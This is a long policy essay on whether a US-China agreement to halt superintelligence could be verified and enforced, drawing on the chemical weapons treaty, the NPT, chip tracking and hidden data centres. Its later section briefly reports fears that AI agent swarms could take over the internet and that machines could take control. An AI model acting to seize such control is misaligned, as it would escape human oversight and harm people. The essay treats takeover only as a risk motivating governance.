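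The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that governments will accept inspections of a dual-use industry. It has 193 members, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They watched members destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, where companies may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors can set their instruments to report only whether a banned chemical is present, which protects commercial secrets in much the same way as the sensor at the missile factory.

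Chemical weapons suit this system because armies need them by the tonne, and making that much takes particular ingredients and large factories. But a country can regrow microbes from a single vial, so it could destroy its entire stock before an inspection and replace it afterwards.

Even so, inspectors have missed hidden stores. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but its forces went on using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. In 2018, a year after inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever done so.

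AI resembles both chemical and biological weapons. Training a powerful model from scratch takes an industrial plant, as does producing chemicals in bulk. But a finished model is a file, and as with a microbe, one stolen or hidden copy is enough to make more.

### Finding the chips

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding chips that already exist, and checking that known chips follow the rules. They expect the second task to fail first, because inspectors can monitor a known chip however small the limit is, but small groups of hidden chips are very hard to find.

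Their figures show how quickly a data centre disappears into its surroundings as it shrinks. They measure size in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit. The last column below estimates how long each site would need for 10²⁵ calculations, if each chip can do 10¹⁵ a second and training uses 40 per cent of that:

| Chips | Power | What an outsider sees | Time for 10²⁵ calculations |
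|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 days |
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 1 month |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | The same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket | 10 months |
| **100** | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospitals also use a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten say a government could also disguise a site, so they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

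How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit set for training runs. Four proposals would ban runs above a fixed size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need three days to reach the lowest limit and about eight years to reach the highest. Better algorithms would shorten that time. If they cut the calculations needed for a given ability to a third each year, then in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations today would take 10²⁵, and the hidden site could train it in a month.

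Inspectors could also work from sales records. Researchers using public information have traced nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips. The gap need not grow if inspectors track every new chip, and they would then have to search for old ones only once.

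A search for small sites would revive the 1963 dispute over inspections. Millions of ordinary buildings use as much electricity as 100 chips. If inspectors screened a million of them with a method that wrongly flags one in a thousand, they would have a thousand innocent sites to visit. No government is likely to allow that many visits a year.

### Ideas, small experiments and existing models

A limit on chips would slow AI but would not stop people from finding better ways to use chips. Scher looks at how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of AI research. He cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret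 team would eventually need many more chips, and inspectors would have the best chance of catching it then.

Scher suggests using this bottleneck by having inspectors review the code for every large training run on known chips and look for unpublished techniques. A secret team could still invent a technique but could not apply it in the big data centres.

Finished models are harder to control because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone with a copy can run it on chips that inspectors don't know about. An agreement that stopped all new training would not stop people from finding dangerous uses for the models they already had. Some of those models may be able to do AI research, and Scher expects AI systems to do much of it by the time governments reach an agreement. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any people.

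That would weaken the method that has worked best against secret weapons programmes. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the defection of Saddam's son-in-law in 1995 led inspectors to much of what Iraq had hidden. Scher recommends strong protection and rewards for whistleblowers, including asylum for their families. He points to the American financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010.

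Suppose 500 people work on a secret AI project and each has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is 39 per cent within a year but only 8 per cent within two months. If AI systems do most of the work and only 50 people know about the project, the chance within a year is 5 per cent. Staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme were probably less likely to talk than the people in this example, since the programme employed tens of thousands and ran for about sixteen years before anyone as senior as Pasechnik defected.

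### What inspectors would learn

Counting chips reveals little new to a rival, because large data centres are already visible from space. A complete register of them would be more sensitive, since a country planning sabotage could use it as a list of targets. But checking what the chips are doing could expose the training code, the data and the model itself. Unlike a warhead, a model could be copied by an inspector who gets access to it. The same chips may also serve a bank in the morning and an army in the afternoon, which makes AI's military and civilian uses hard to separate, a problem that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine in *Dual Use Deception*.

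Engineers are trying to design checks that reveal less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a chatbot's answers contain very little data. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow connections to the outside, and would not need to see the code. Like the sensor at the missile factory, this check would distinguish permitted from prohibited activity without revealing much else.

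In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six separate layers of checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat them all. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A company would declare what its chips had been doing, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

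*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips, without either side having to trust the other's processors. These records could help inspectors check what a company declared.

All of these proposals have gaps, which their authors mostly admit:

| Proposal | Main gaps |
|---|---|
| **Scher and Thiergart** | Most of the methods need years of development. |
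| **Baker and colleagues** | Cheats could probably get round the technical layers today. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months. |
| **Koopmanschap and Barten** | The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis. They don't model how the United States and China would check on each other, or what would follow if one caught the other cheating. |
| **Scher** | Secret data centres could escape nearly every check, and governments could misuse some of the checks for repression. |
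| ***Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*** | It can't find chips that nobody has declared. |

Governments don't yet have even a simple version of such checks at home. The European Union, the United States and Britain have all taken an interest in how much computing power companies use to train AI, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none has an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

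Daley thinks progress on one of these problems can make another worse. Better AI helps inspectors spot cheating, but it also helps them work out secrets from the same records. Countries then reveal less, the remaining doubt grows, and domestic opponents of the agreement demand closer inspections. He therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China could still carry out large training runs but would announce them and allow monitoring, so that each had some warning of what the other was doing. He accepts that a country expecting to win the race outright would have no reason to agree.

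### Experiments that could settle the question

By 1988 the United States had still not ratified a 1974 treaty with the Soviet Union that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, partly because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Scientists from the two countries addressed that doubt by experiment. In August 1988 Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure an American explosion in Nevada, and a month later Americans did the same in Kazakhstan. The two governments then agreed on verification procedures, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

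Governments could learn a lot about AI limits from similar trials. In one, a friendly government would hide several sites of 1,000 and 10,000 chips, with a real budget for disguise, and a separate team would look for them using satellites, electricity records and chip sales. The organisers should report how long each search took and how many buildings without hidden chips the team wanted to enter. Search time matters because a site with 10,000 chips needs only a month to reach 10²⁵ calculations. A team with a 10 per cent chance of finding a site each month has a 72 per cent chance of finding it within a year. If most of the larger sites stayed hidden for a year, a low limit on training would be unenforceable until inspectors had accounted for nearly all the missing chips.

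Another trial would test the monitoring of known chips. Skilled engineers would try to disguise a forbidden training run in a monitored data centre as ordinary use. A second group would try to reconstruct the company's AI model or methods from everything the inspectors collected. The monitoring would have to defeat both groups at the same level of strictness, since Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a system strict enough to catch cheats is useless if it reveals too much. If engineers kept failing to find such a level, that would be good evidence that the obstacle is more than a lack of research.

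If the trials went well, the United States and China could repeat the 1988 experiment with one data centre each, choosing sites that do routine commercial work so that neither risked its best models. Either government might refuse for fear of spies, and given what happened in Iraq, the other should be slow to treat a refusal as proof of cheating.

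## How many have to agree? Nuclear weapons and AI

Only two governments had to agree to the 1988 experiment. An agreement to hold off on building superintelligence might need many more parties, because other countries, dozens of companies and perhaps one day anyone with enough chips could build it anyway. People who think the number can stay small usually point to nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have after eighty years.

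The nuclear record is mixed, though. Far fewer states acquired nuclear weapons than experts had predicted (horizontal proliferation), but the arsenals of states that already had them grew for about forty years (vertical proliferation).

### Forecasts of a crowded nuclear club

Early in 1949, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. It tested one in August 1949. Experts then began to expect the bomb to spread almost everywhere. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation" to build atomic weapons once it was able to.

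Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, recounts in the magazine Asterisk how such views reached the White House. In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy in a secret study that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, and that many others could follow as it became two to five times cheaper. A month later Kennedy gave his public warning of 15 to 25 nuclear powers. This is what became of McNamara's eight:

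| Country | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **China** | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| **Israel** | Built one secretly in 1967 |
| **India** | Tested a device in 1974 |
| **South Africa** | Built six bombs and dismantled them in 1989 |
| **Australia, Japan, Sweden, West Germany** | Never built one |

Only China and Israel had built the bomb by his deadline. Pakistan and North Korea, which weren't on his list, built it later. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, five in the first 19 years and five in the next 42. No other country has done so since North Korea's first test in 2006.

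Horovitz and Schneider (2026) count more than 20 states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1970, in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, a paper for the German research institute SWP. By their count, only India, Pakistan and North Korea among these states have nuclear weapons today. At least nine countries did serious work towards a bomb without getting one: Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Sweden, Syria and Taiwan. Nobody can give exact totals, because governments hide such programmes and researchers disagree about what counts as one. Four countries gave up weapons they already had. South Africa had built its own, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union.

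Healey wrongly assumed that a country builds the bomb when it can. Most countries that could have built one decided they were better off without it. This is good evidence against the idea that competition forces every state to take up whatever its rivals have.

The forecasts may also have failed partly because people believed them. Kennedy's fears were one reason his successors negotiated a treaty, so he may have been right about what would happen if nobody acted.

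### A plan that needed only two governments

Before trying to limit the number of nuclear powers, governments discussed having none. Early in 1946 an American committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, concluded that inspections alone could not provide security while nations were rivals. It proposed that a United Nations agency own every uranium mine, refinery and reactor that could produce bomb material, and supply countries with fuel for peaceful uses. Any secret national plant would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose.

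The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the UN in June. He added that no country should be able to veto punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Each government asked the other to take the greater risk, and the talks failed.

Hatz cites researchers who also blame excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. But a better offer might not have worked. Andrei Gromyko, who rejected the Baruch Plan for the Soviet Union, was certain decades later that Stalin would not have given up his bomb project, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs.

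In the excerpt from *Army of None* published by AI Safety Fundamentals, Scharre calls the number of countries that must take part a critical factor in whether a ban succeeds, and says that arms control was easier in the Cold War because there were only two great powers. But the failure of the Baruch Plan shows that a small number isn't enough. In 1946, one country had the bomb, and only one other was likely to build it within the next few years. The two powers went on to build tens of thousands of warheads each, and still had 57,000 between them when the Cold War ended. They have since dismantled most of these, and have a little over 10,000 left.

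The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless cooperated to keep other countries from getting the bomb. One explanation, which Hatz takes from a RAND study, is that by the 1960s each could destroy the other no matter what the other did. Another thousand warheads would not change that, but another nuclear power might start a war that drew them both in. The two countries negotiated in Geneva from 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

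The treaty's members have very different obligations. The 186 without nuclear weapons promise never to get them, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get help with nuclear power. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to give their weapons to others, and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, without a deadline. So the depth of cooperation was considerable for a country like Sweden, which had worked on a bomb, and close to zero for the superpowers.

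### What kept the number down

The treaty was weak at first. France and China stayed out until 1992, and several countries with weapons programmes also stayed out. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Central Intelligence Agency had expected only one new nuclear power in the decade to 1976, but now it listed ten candidates.

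The shock led governments to strengthen the rules. Exporters of nuclear technology agreed on a list of items they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their policies. The United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear materials from countries that had not ratified the treaty. Until then, Henry Kissinger had privately told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, because he wanted to keep China unsure of Japan's intentions. The treaty grew from 46 members to 91 by 1975.

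These controls made the bomb slower and more expensive to build. Exporters most closely watched the equipment for making bomb fuel, since the fuel is the hardest part to get. They all had to apply the same rules, or buyers would have gone to the least strict supplier. Pakistan evaded the rules through a smuggling network run by the engineer A. Q. Khan, who later sold to other countries.

Inspections improved more slowly. Countries choose which sites to declare. In the early 1990s the IAEA learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme. It then drew up stricter rules, which 140 states have accepted.

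Alliances reduced the demand for the bomb. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed the nuclear ambitions of its allies. American pressure ended the weapons programmes of South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on the United States for protection.

Governments used sanctions and force against some of the rest, with mixed results. The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and North Korea built the bomb anyway. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. The attack on Syria ended its programme, but the one on Iraq seems to have pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger secret effort.

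Robichaud thinks the norm against getting nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of this, since most governments came to see little value in them. Regional treaties helped by reassuring neighbours. The first, signed in 1967, eventually covered all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean. Argentina and Brazil, which had been watching each other's nuclear work for years, opened their plants to joint inspection in 1991. As in a stag hunt, each was willing to stop if the other did, and both stopped.

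### Whether the treaty itself made a difference

The alliances might have worked without a treaty. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of the two by comparing treaty members with non-members, but governments choose whether to join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and the other 20 each have a 10 per cent chance of starting a programme in any year, whether or not they have signed anything. If all 80 join the treaty and so do 4 of the 20, about 0.5 per cent of members will start a programme each year, compared with 10 per cent of non-members. The treaty will seem to have cut the rate about twentyfold, even though it had no effect.

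Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year from its known circumstances, then matched members with non-members that looked very similar that year. A non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14 per cent chance. If those rates held for ten years, about half of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons, compared with about one in nine members.

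Of thirteen earlier studies they reviewed, six had linked the treaty with less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no clear relationship. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but warns that statistics may never settle the question. A government that wants the bomb has every reason to hide its intentions, so two countries with quite different aims can look alike in the data. But such a hidden difference would have to be large to reverse the result.

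Another piece of evidence is that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty's inspections, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* points out. North Korea came closest. It extracted plutonium while it was a member, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, which is fairly slow for a breakout.

The treaty therefore probably reduced the number of countries that tried, although nobody can say by how much. This finding applies only to countries without the bomb. It is not evidence that the treaty restrained the nuclear powers, whose combined number of warheads kept growing for almost two decades after 1968.

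### The nuclear regime in 2026

Members review the treaty every few years. This spring's conference in New York ended without an agreed statement, the first time three in a row have done so. The last draft asked for very little, but the United States wanted it to mention Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran refused to be singled out. Horovitz and Schneider think the failure matters less than it seems, because almost every government still wants few countries to have nuclear weapons.

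They are more worried about the alliances. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and in return Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia has since invaded, and has used nuclear threats to deter other countries from helping Ukraine. American allies are also less sure that the United States would defend them. Politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany have discussed whether their countries might need nuclear options of their own, and there are similar debates in South Korea and Japan. Three of these countries were on McNamara's list. None of the American allies is known to have decided to build a bomb, but if some did, it would suggest that American protection had restrained them more than the treaty they signed had.

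In Iran, military attacks have disrupted inspections. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States later joined in. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors back into any bombed site since. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. A second war, which began in February 2026, brought more attacks on nuclear sites (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In November the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA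 to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

North Korea expelled the last IAEA inspectors in 2009, so the agency relies on satellite images and public sources. These show that North Korea finished the outside of another extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon in October, about six weeks after starting work, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

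The nuclear non-proliferation regime has survived North Korea's defection for two decades. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) explains that this is possible because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did. An agreement against superintelligence might not survive even one defection. If each party has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is about 90 per cent for two parties, 60 per cent for ten and 8 per cent for fifty.

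### Counting the actors in AI

In late 2026 the strongest public AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a few others close behind. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese and trail by some months. By comparison, the fifth country to test an atomic bomb did so 19 years after the first.

The number that matters for an agreement is smaller than the number of developers, because governments can compel most of them to comply:

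| Group | Roughly how many | Who could compel them |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments of the leading countries** | 2 | Nobody |
| **Companies with the strongest models** | 3, and a few close behind | Mainly the US government |
| **Developers of the best open-weight models** | A handful | Mainly the Chinese government |
| **Makers of advanced chips and of the machines that produce them** | A handful | The governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others |
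| **People who can run or modify a published model** | Too many to count | Hardly anybody |

Emery-Xu and colleagues think it helps coordination that companies are ahead of governments in AI. States often break treaties, but a company has to obey the law wherever it does business, and even countries with little AI industry of their own can fine Google billions. They add that governments may try to take over AI development once they see how powerful the technology is, which would remove this advantage.

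So Grace's count of about five people is reasonable for the front of the race. But a halt that covered only the leading companies would last about as long as their lead. If the open-weight developers were six months behind and kept their pace, they would catch up in six months. Catching up might take longer if they had been learning from the leaders' models. The Chinese government would therefore have to restrain its own companies from the start, and also stop them from publishing the most capable models. That would hurt them more than it would hurt the leaders, since giving models away is one way for a company that is behind to win users.

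How many countries must agree also depends on how negotiators write the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any forty other countries had ratified it, so nobody had to wait for France, China or India. The 1996 ban on nuclear tests is still not in force because all 44 countries named in it must ratify it, so any one of them can block it. An AI treaty could follow the first model and take effect once the United States, China and the countries that make AI chips had ratified it. Its members could then press other countries to join.

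### Uranium and chips as chokepoints

A chokepoint is a scarce input through which governments can control a technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the inputs to AI into algorithms, data and computing power. People can copy or steal the first two, so anyone who wants to limit the number of AI developers has to rely mainly on chips. Several proposals already treat advanced chips much as the nuclear regime treats bomb fuel. The two have some important differences:

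| | Bomb fuel | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can make it** | Any determined state, given time | A few companies, which depend on one another |
| **Amount that matters** | About 25 kg of highly enriched uranium | Thousands of chips or more |
| **Peaceful version** | Reactor fuel, which is too weak for a bomb | The same chip |
| **Effect of better science** | The amount needed changes little | The number needed keeps falling |
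| **Use** | One bomb | One model after another |
| **Lifetime** | Effectively unlimited | Several years |

Advanced chips are in some ways a better chokepoint than enriched uranium. North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, can enrich uranium, but no country can yet make the most advanced chips entirely on its own. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had to coordinate many exporters, whereas a few governments could cut off the supply of advanced chips. American export controls already take advantage of this concentration. Chipmakers abroad depend on American design software, and a company that defies the controls risks losing access to it.

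Chips also wear out or become outdated. If a country could no longer get new chips and a fifth of its working chips failed each year, it would have about a third of them left after five years. By contrast, a country can keep highly enriched uranium for as long as it likes.

The main weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that AI has no clearly separate peaceful version. Uranium for power stations is usually enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and uranium for bombs to about 90 per cent. Inspectors can measure the difference, so a country can have nuclear power without having bomb material. The percentages make the gap look larger than it is, because making reactor fuel is more than half of the work of making bomb fuel. Nobody can tell from a chip whether it will run a hospital's software or train a superintelligence. The closest equivalent to an enrichment level is the number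 of chips in one connected group, since large training runs need many of them working together.

That limit would have to tighten as algorithms improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a rule that covered groups of 100,000 chips would have to cover groups of about 3,700 after three years to stay equally strict. It would apply to more and more ordinary businesses. The nuclear regime didn't face this problem, because a bomb needs about as much uranium now as it did in the 1960s.

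Chip controls may also give the countries they target a reason to build their own industry. Rosenthal and Stern (2019) observe in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* that secrecy and denial lose their value as industry spreads and information becomes global. They cite the American attempt to keep atomic secrets after 1945, which did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Chip controls may therefore keep the number of AI powers down for some years without settling which countries will eventually join them.

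### A nonproliferation regime for AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a regime for AI that they call NPT+. It has three parts:

1. A few leading states have the most advanced AI, and cooperate to keep the technology from spreading further.
2. Those states agree on norms for how they use it.
3. Everyone else gets a share of the benefits.

They think this would be easier to set up than a treaty that limited the leading states themselves. Those states would like it because it protects their position, and they could impose much of it without anyone else's consent, as the United States has done with chip controls. Inspectors would mostly have to follow goods across borders, which is less intrusive than checking what a government does at home. A violation by a small country would also be less alarming than one by a rival.

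They also think history favours it, because it is the only multilateral approach to a powerful military technology with a strong precedent. They looked at arms treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers gave up a powerful weapon that had no substitute. Governments that renounced germ weapons could rely on nuclear ones. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from orbit mattered little to countries that had missiles on the ground. In a 1972 treaty, the superpowers limited missile defences that hardly worked, and the United States withdrew once it thought better ones were possible.

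The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the best challenge to this claim, because it limited battleships, then the main measure of naval power. But the navies kept most of their strength and soon began competing in cruisers instead.

Sharing the benefits may be easier with AI than it was with nuclear power. In the 1950s, the United States' Atoms for Peace programme spread civilian nuclear technology around the world, which also brought many countries closer to making bomb fuel. An AI company can let people use a model over the internet without giving them the model. If the leading states guaranteed this access, other countries could have the medical and economic gains without the ability to build a superintelligence. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal that Hatz describes, has the same purpose. Its members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits widely and restrict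 chip exports to countries that refused to take part. Countries that relied on access to the models would still have to trust the leading states not to cut them off.

Emery-Xu and colleagues still expect trouble. Companies that want to sell the technology would press for looser rules, and the pressure would grow as people felt safer. After the Cold War, for example, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to communist countries with a much weaker arrangement. Leading states also make exceptions for friends. The United States kept sending aid to Pakistan for most of the 1980s, although it knew Pakistan was working on a bomb, because it wanted help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. China or the United States might do the same for a friendly government that wanted advanced AI.

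### Police who go on racing

NPT+ leaves the leading states free to compete with one another, just as the nuclear treaty did. The nuclear race was dangerous and expensive, but extra warheads eventually brought so little advantage that both superpowers could accept cuts. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that nonproliferation would work well for AI if the reward for taking risks also fell, for instance if researchers learned to control powerful systems and nobody gained much by using riskier ones. If it never falls, they think nonproliferation alone will eventually fail.

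A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose each country or company in the race has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in the first year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster within ten years is then:

| | 2 racers | 10 racers |
|---|---|---|
| **The yearly risk stays at 5 per cent** | 64% | 99% |
| **The yearly risk halves every year** | 18% | 64% |

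Reducing the number of racers from ten to two helps in both cases. But two racers whose risk stays constant are about as dangerous over ten years as ten racers whose risk halves every year. The table may also understate the danger with two racers, because in some models of technology races, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Two governments that each feared losing might take more risks than ten companies with a clear leader.

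Whether nonproliferation is the right goal therefore depends on which danger people are worried about. If they fear that terrorists will use AI to make a new disease, every extra group with a capable model adds to the danger, and keeping the number of groups small is most of the solution. If they fear a superintelligence that nobody can control, the danger comes from the leading countries and companies, which would also be enforcing the rules. Someone who fears both would want NPT+ and a limit on the front-runners, but the history of the bomb is a good precedent only for NPT+.

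The leading states might still find it easier to limit themselves after limiting everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this argument about the nuclear treaties, saying that the United States and Russia could cut their arsenals partly because they didn't have to worry about dozens of new nuclear powers. But the two countries' combined warhead total kept growing until the mid-1980s, about 15 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. If AI moves as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a similar delay would be far too long.

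Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss a bolder alternative that revives the idea behind the Baruch Plan, in which one international body would do all the most advanced work. This would end the race between the leaders instead of only reducing the number of competitors. Any large project outside the body would be a violation, so inspectors would have less to find out. But countries would have to give up some national independence, which Washington and Moscow refused to do in 1946. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which approach is the most feasible.

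### How to tell whether numbers are the obstacle

People who doubt an AI agreement often say that there are too many actors. An agreement could fail in two ways, and the evidence for each would look different. The United States and China might agree, but others might wreck the agreement. Or the two governments might fail to agree even if no one else were involved, just as the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controlling nuclear weapons in 1946.

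Researchers can test the first possibility by recording how quickly new abilities spread. For each important ability, they would note when the first, second, fifth and twentieth organisations reached it, and the number and kind of chips each used. If organisations that can't buy the best chips fall further behind each year, then chips are a chokepoint and the number of actors can stay small. If they keep up, a treaty would soon have to include far more parties than the two leading states. It would also be useful to know how dangerous models a year behind the leaders are. If such models could already help a small group cause mass deaths, even a short lag would make the number of parties very large.

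The second possibility calls for a small agreement that no third party could spoil. For example, Washington and Beijing might each promise to announce their largest training runs, a bargain that Daley considers. The promise would be useful to both whether or not other countries joined, and each government can order its own companies to comply. If they still could not agree, the obstacle would be distrust or conflicting aims, which reducing the number of actors would not remove.

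Negotiators could also ask a reluctant government which countries would have to ratify a treaty before it took effect. If the government gave a short list and stuck to it, the number of countries needed would be a manageable problem. If it added another country whenever the last one signed, it would probably have refused even a treaty with one other country.

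## Do states act before a disaster?

The United States and China would also have to agree to halt superintelligence before anyone builds it, because if the people who fear it are right, there may be nobody left to negotiate afterwards. Governments signed the nuclear treaties after Hiroshima and the ozone treaty after scientists had found the hole over Antarctica. Sceptics conclude that governments won't act on a forecast, however good the inspections.

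### From warning to agreement

The table shows, for each of the four main cases, the time between an early, prominent warning and the agreement that people now cite. Choosing the warning takes some judgement, and another historian might pick a date several years earlier or later.

| | Early warning | Harm became obvious | Agreement | Years from warning | Years from harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
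| **CFCs** | 1974: two chemists predict ozone loss | 1985: the ozone hole | 1987 | 13 | 2 |
| **Nuclear weapons** | June 1945: scientists on the bomb project predict an arms race | August 1945: Hiroshima | 1968 | 23 | 23 |
| **Biological weapons** | 1925: governments agree not to use them in war | 1940: Japan drops plague-infected fleas on China | 1972 | 47 | 32 |
| **Whaling** | Mid-1920s: a League of Nations adviser warns of extinction | 1963: scientists report that the largest species have collapsed | 1982 | More than 55 | 19 |

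The shortest time from warning to agreement was 13 years. If we count from the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on AI, the same delay would bring a treaty in 2036. If we count instead from 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, governments have already gone longer without an agreement on AI than they took to reach one on whaling.

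Some people in the industry think they have much less time than that. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

How much a delay matters depends on the yearly risk. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent a year. The chance of avoiding one is then 51 per cent over 13 years and 90 per cent over two years. If the yearly risk is 20 per cent, these figures fall to 5 and 64 per cent. A long delay would also make a limit on computing power out of date. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a limit that negotiators chose at the start would be about 1.6 million times too loose after 13 years.

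But most of the time shown in the table passed before governments wanted a treaty, and once they did, they could move quickly. Formal talks on the ozone protocol took nine months. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the partial test ban in ten days, after years of failing to agree on a complete one. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention requiring countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents.

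States sometimes act before a disaster. The ozone hole had hurt hardly anybody by 1987, and the research flights that firmly linked it to CFCs reported their results after the Montreal Protocol was ready for signature. The negotiators were acting on a forecast and one alarming measurement. The test ban came less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which the two superpowers came close to nuclear war but avoided it. States do seem to need something that frightens them, but a near miss may be enough.

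### Bans that came before the harm

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a new initiative whose organisers want governments, companies and security experts to shape AI together while they still can. Governments and scientists have acted that early in at least four past cases.

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies had the technology but had not used it widely. A Chinese company was offering a portable laser weapon for sale, and that month the US Army cancelled one that was close to production. So rivals had at least some interest in the weapon, but they gave up very little by banning it. A soldier can usually shoot an enemy he can see well enough to blind, and the ban still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or damage sensors.

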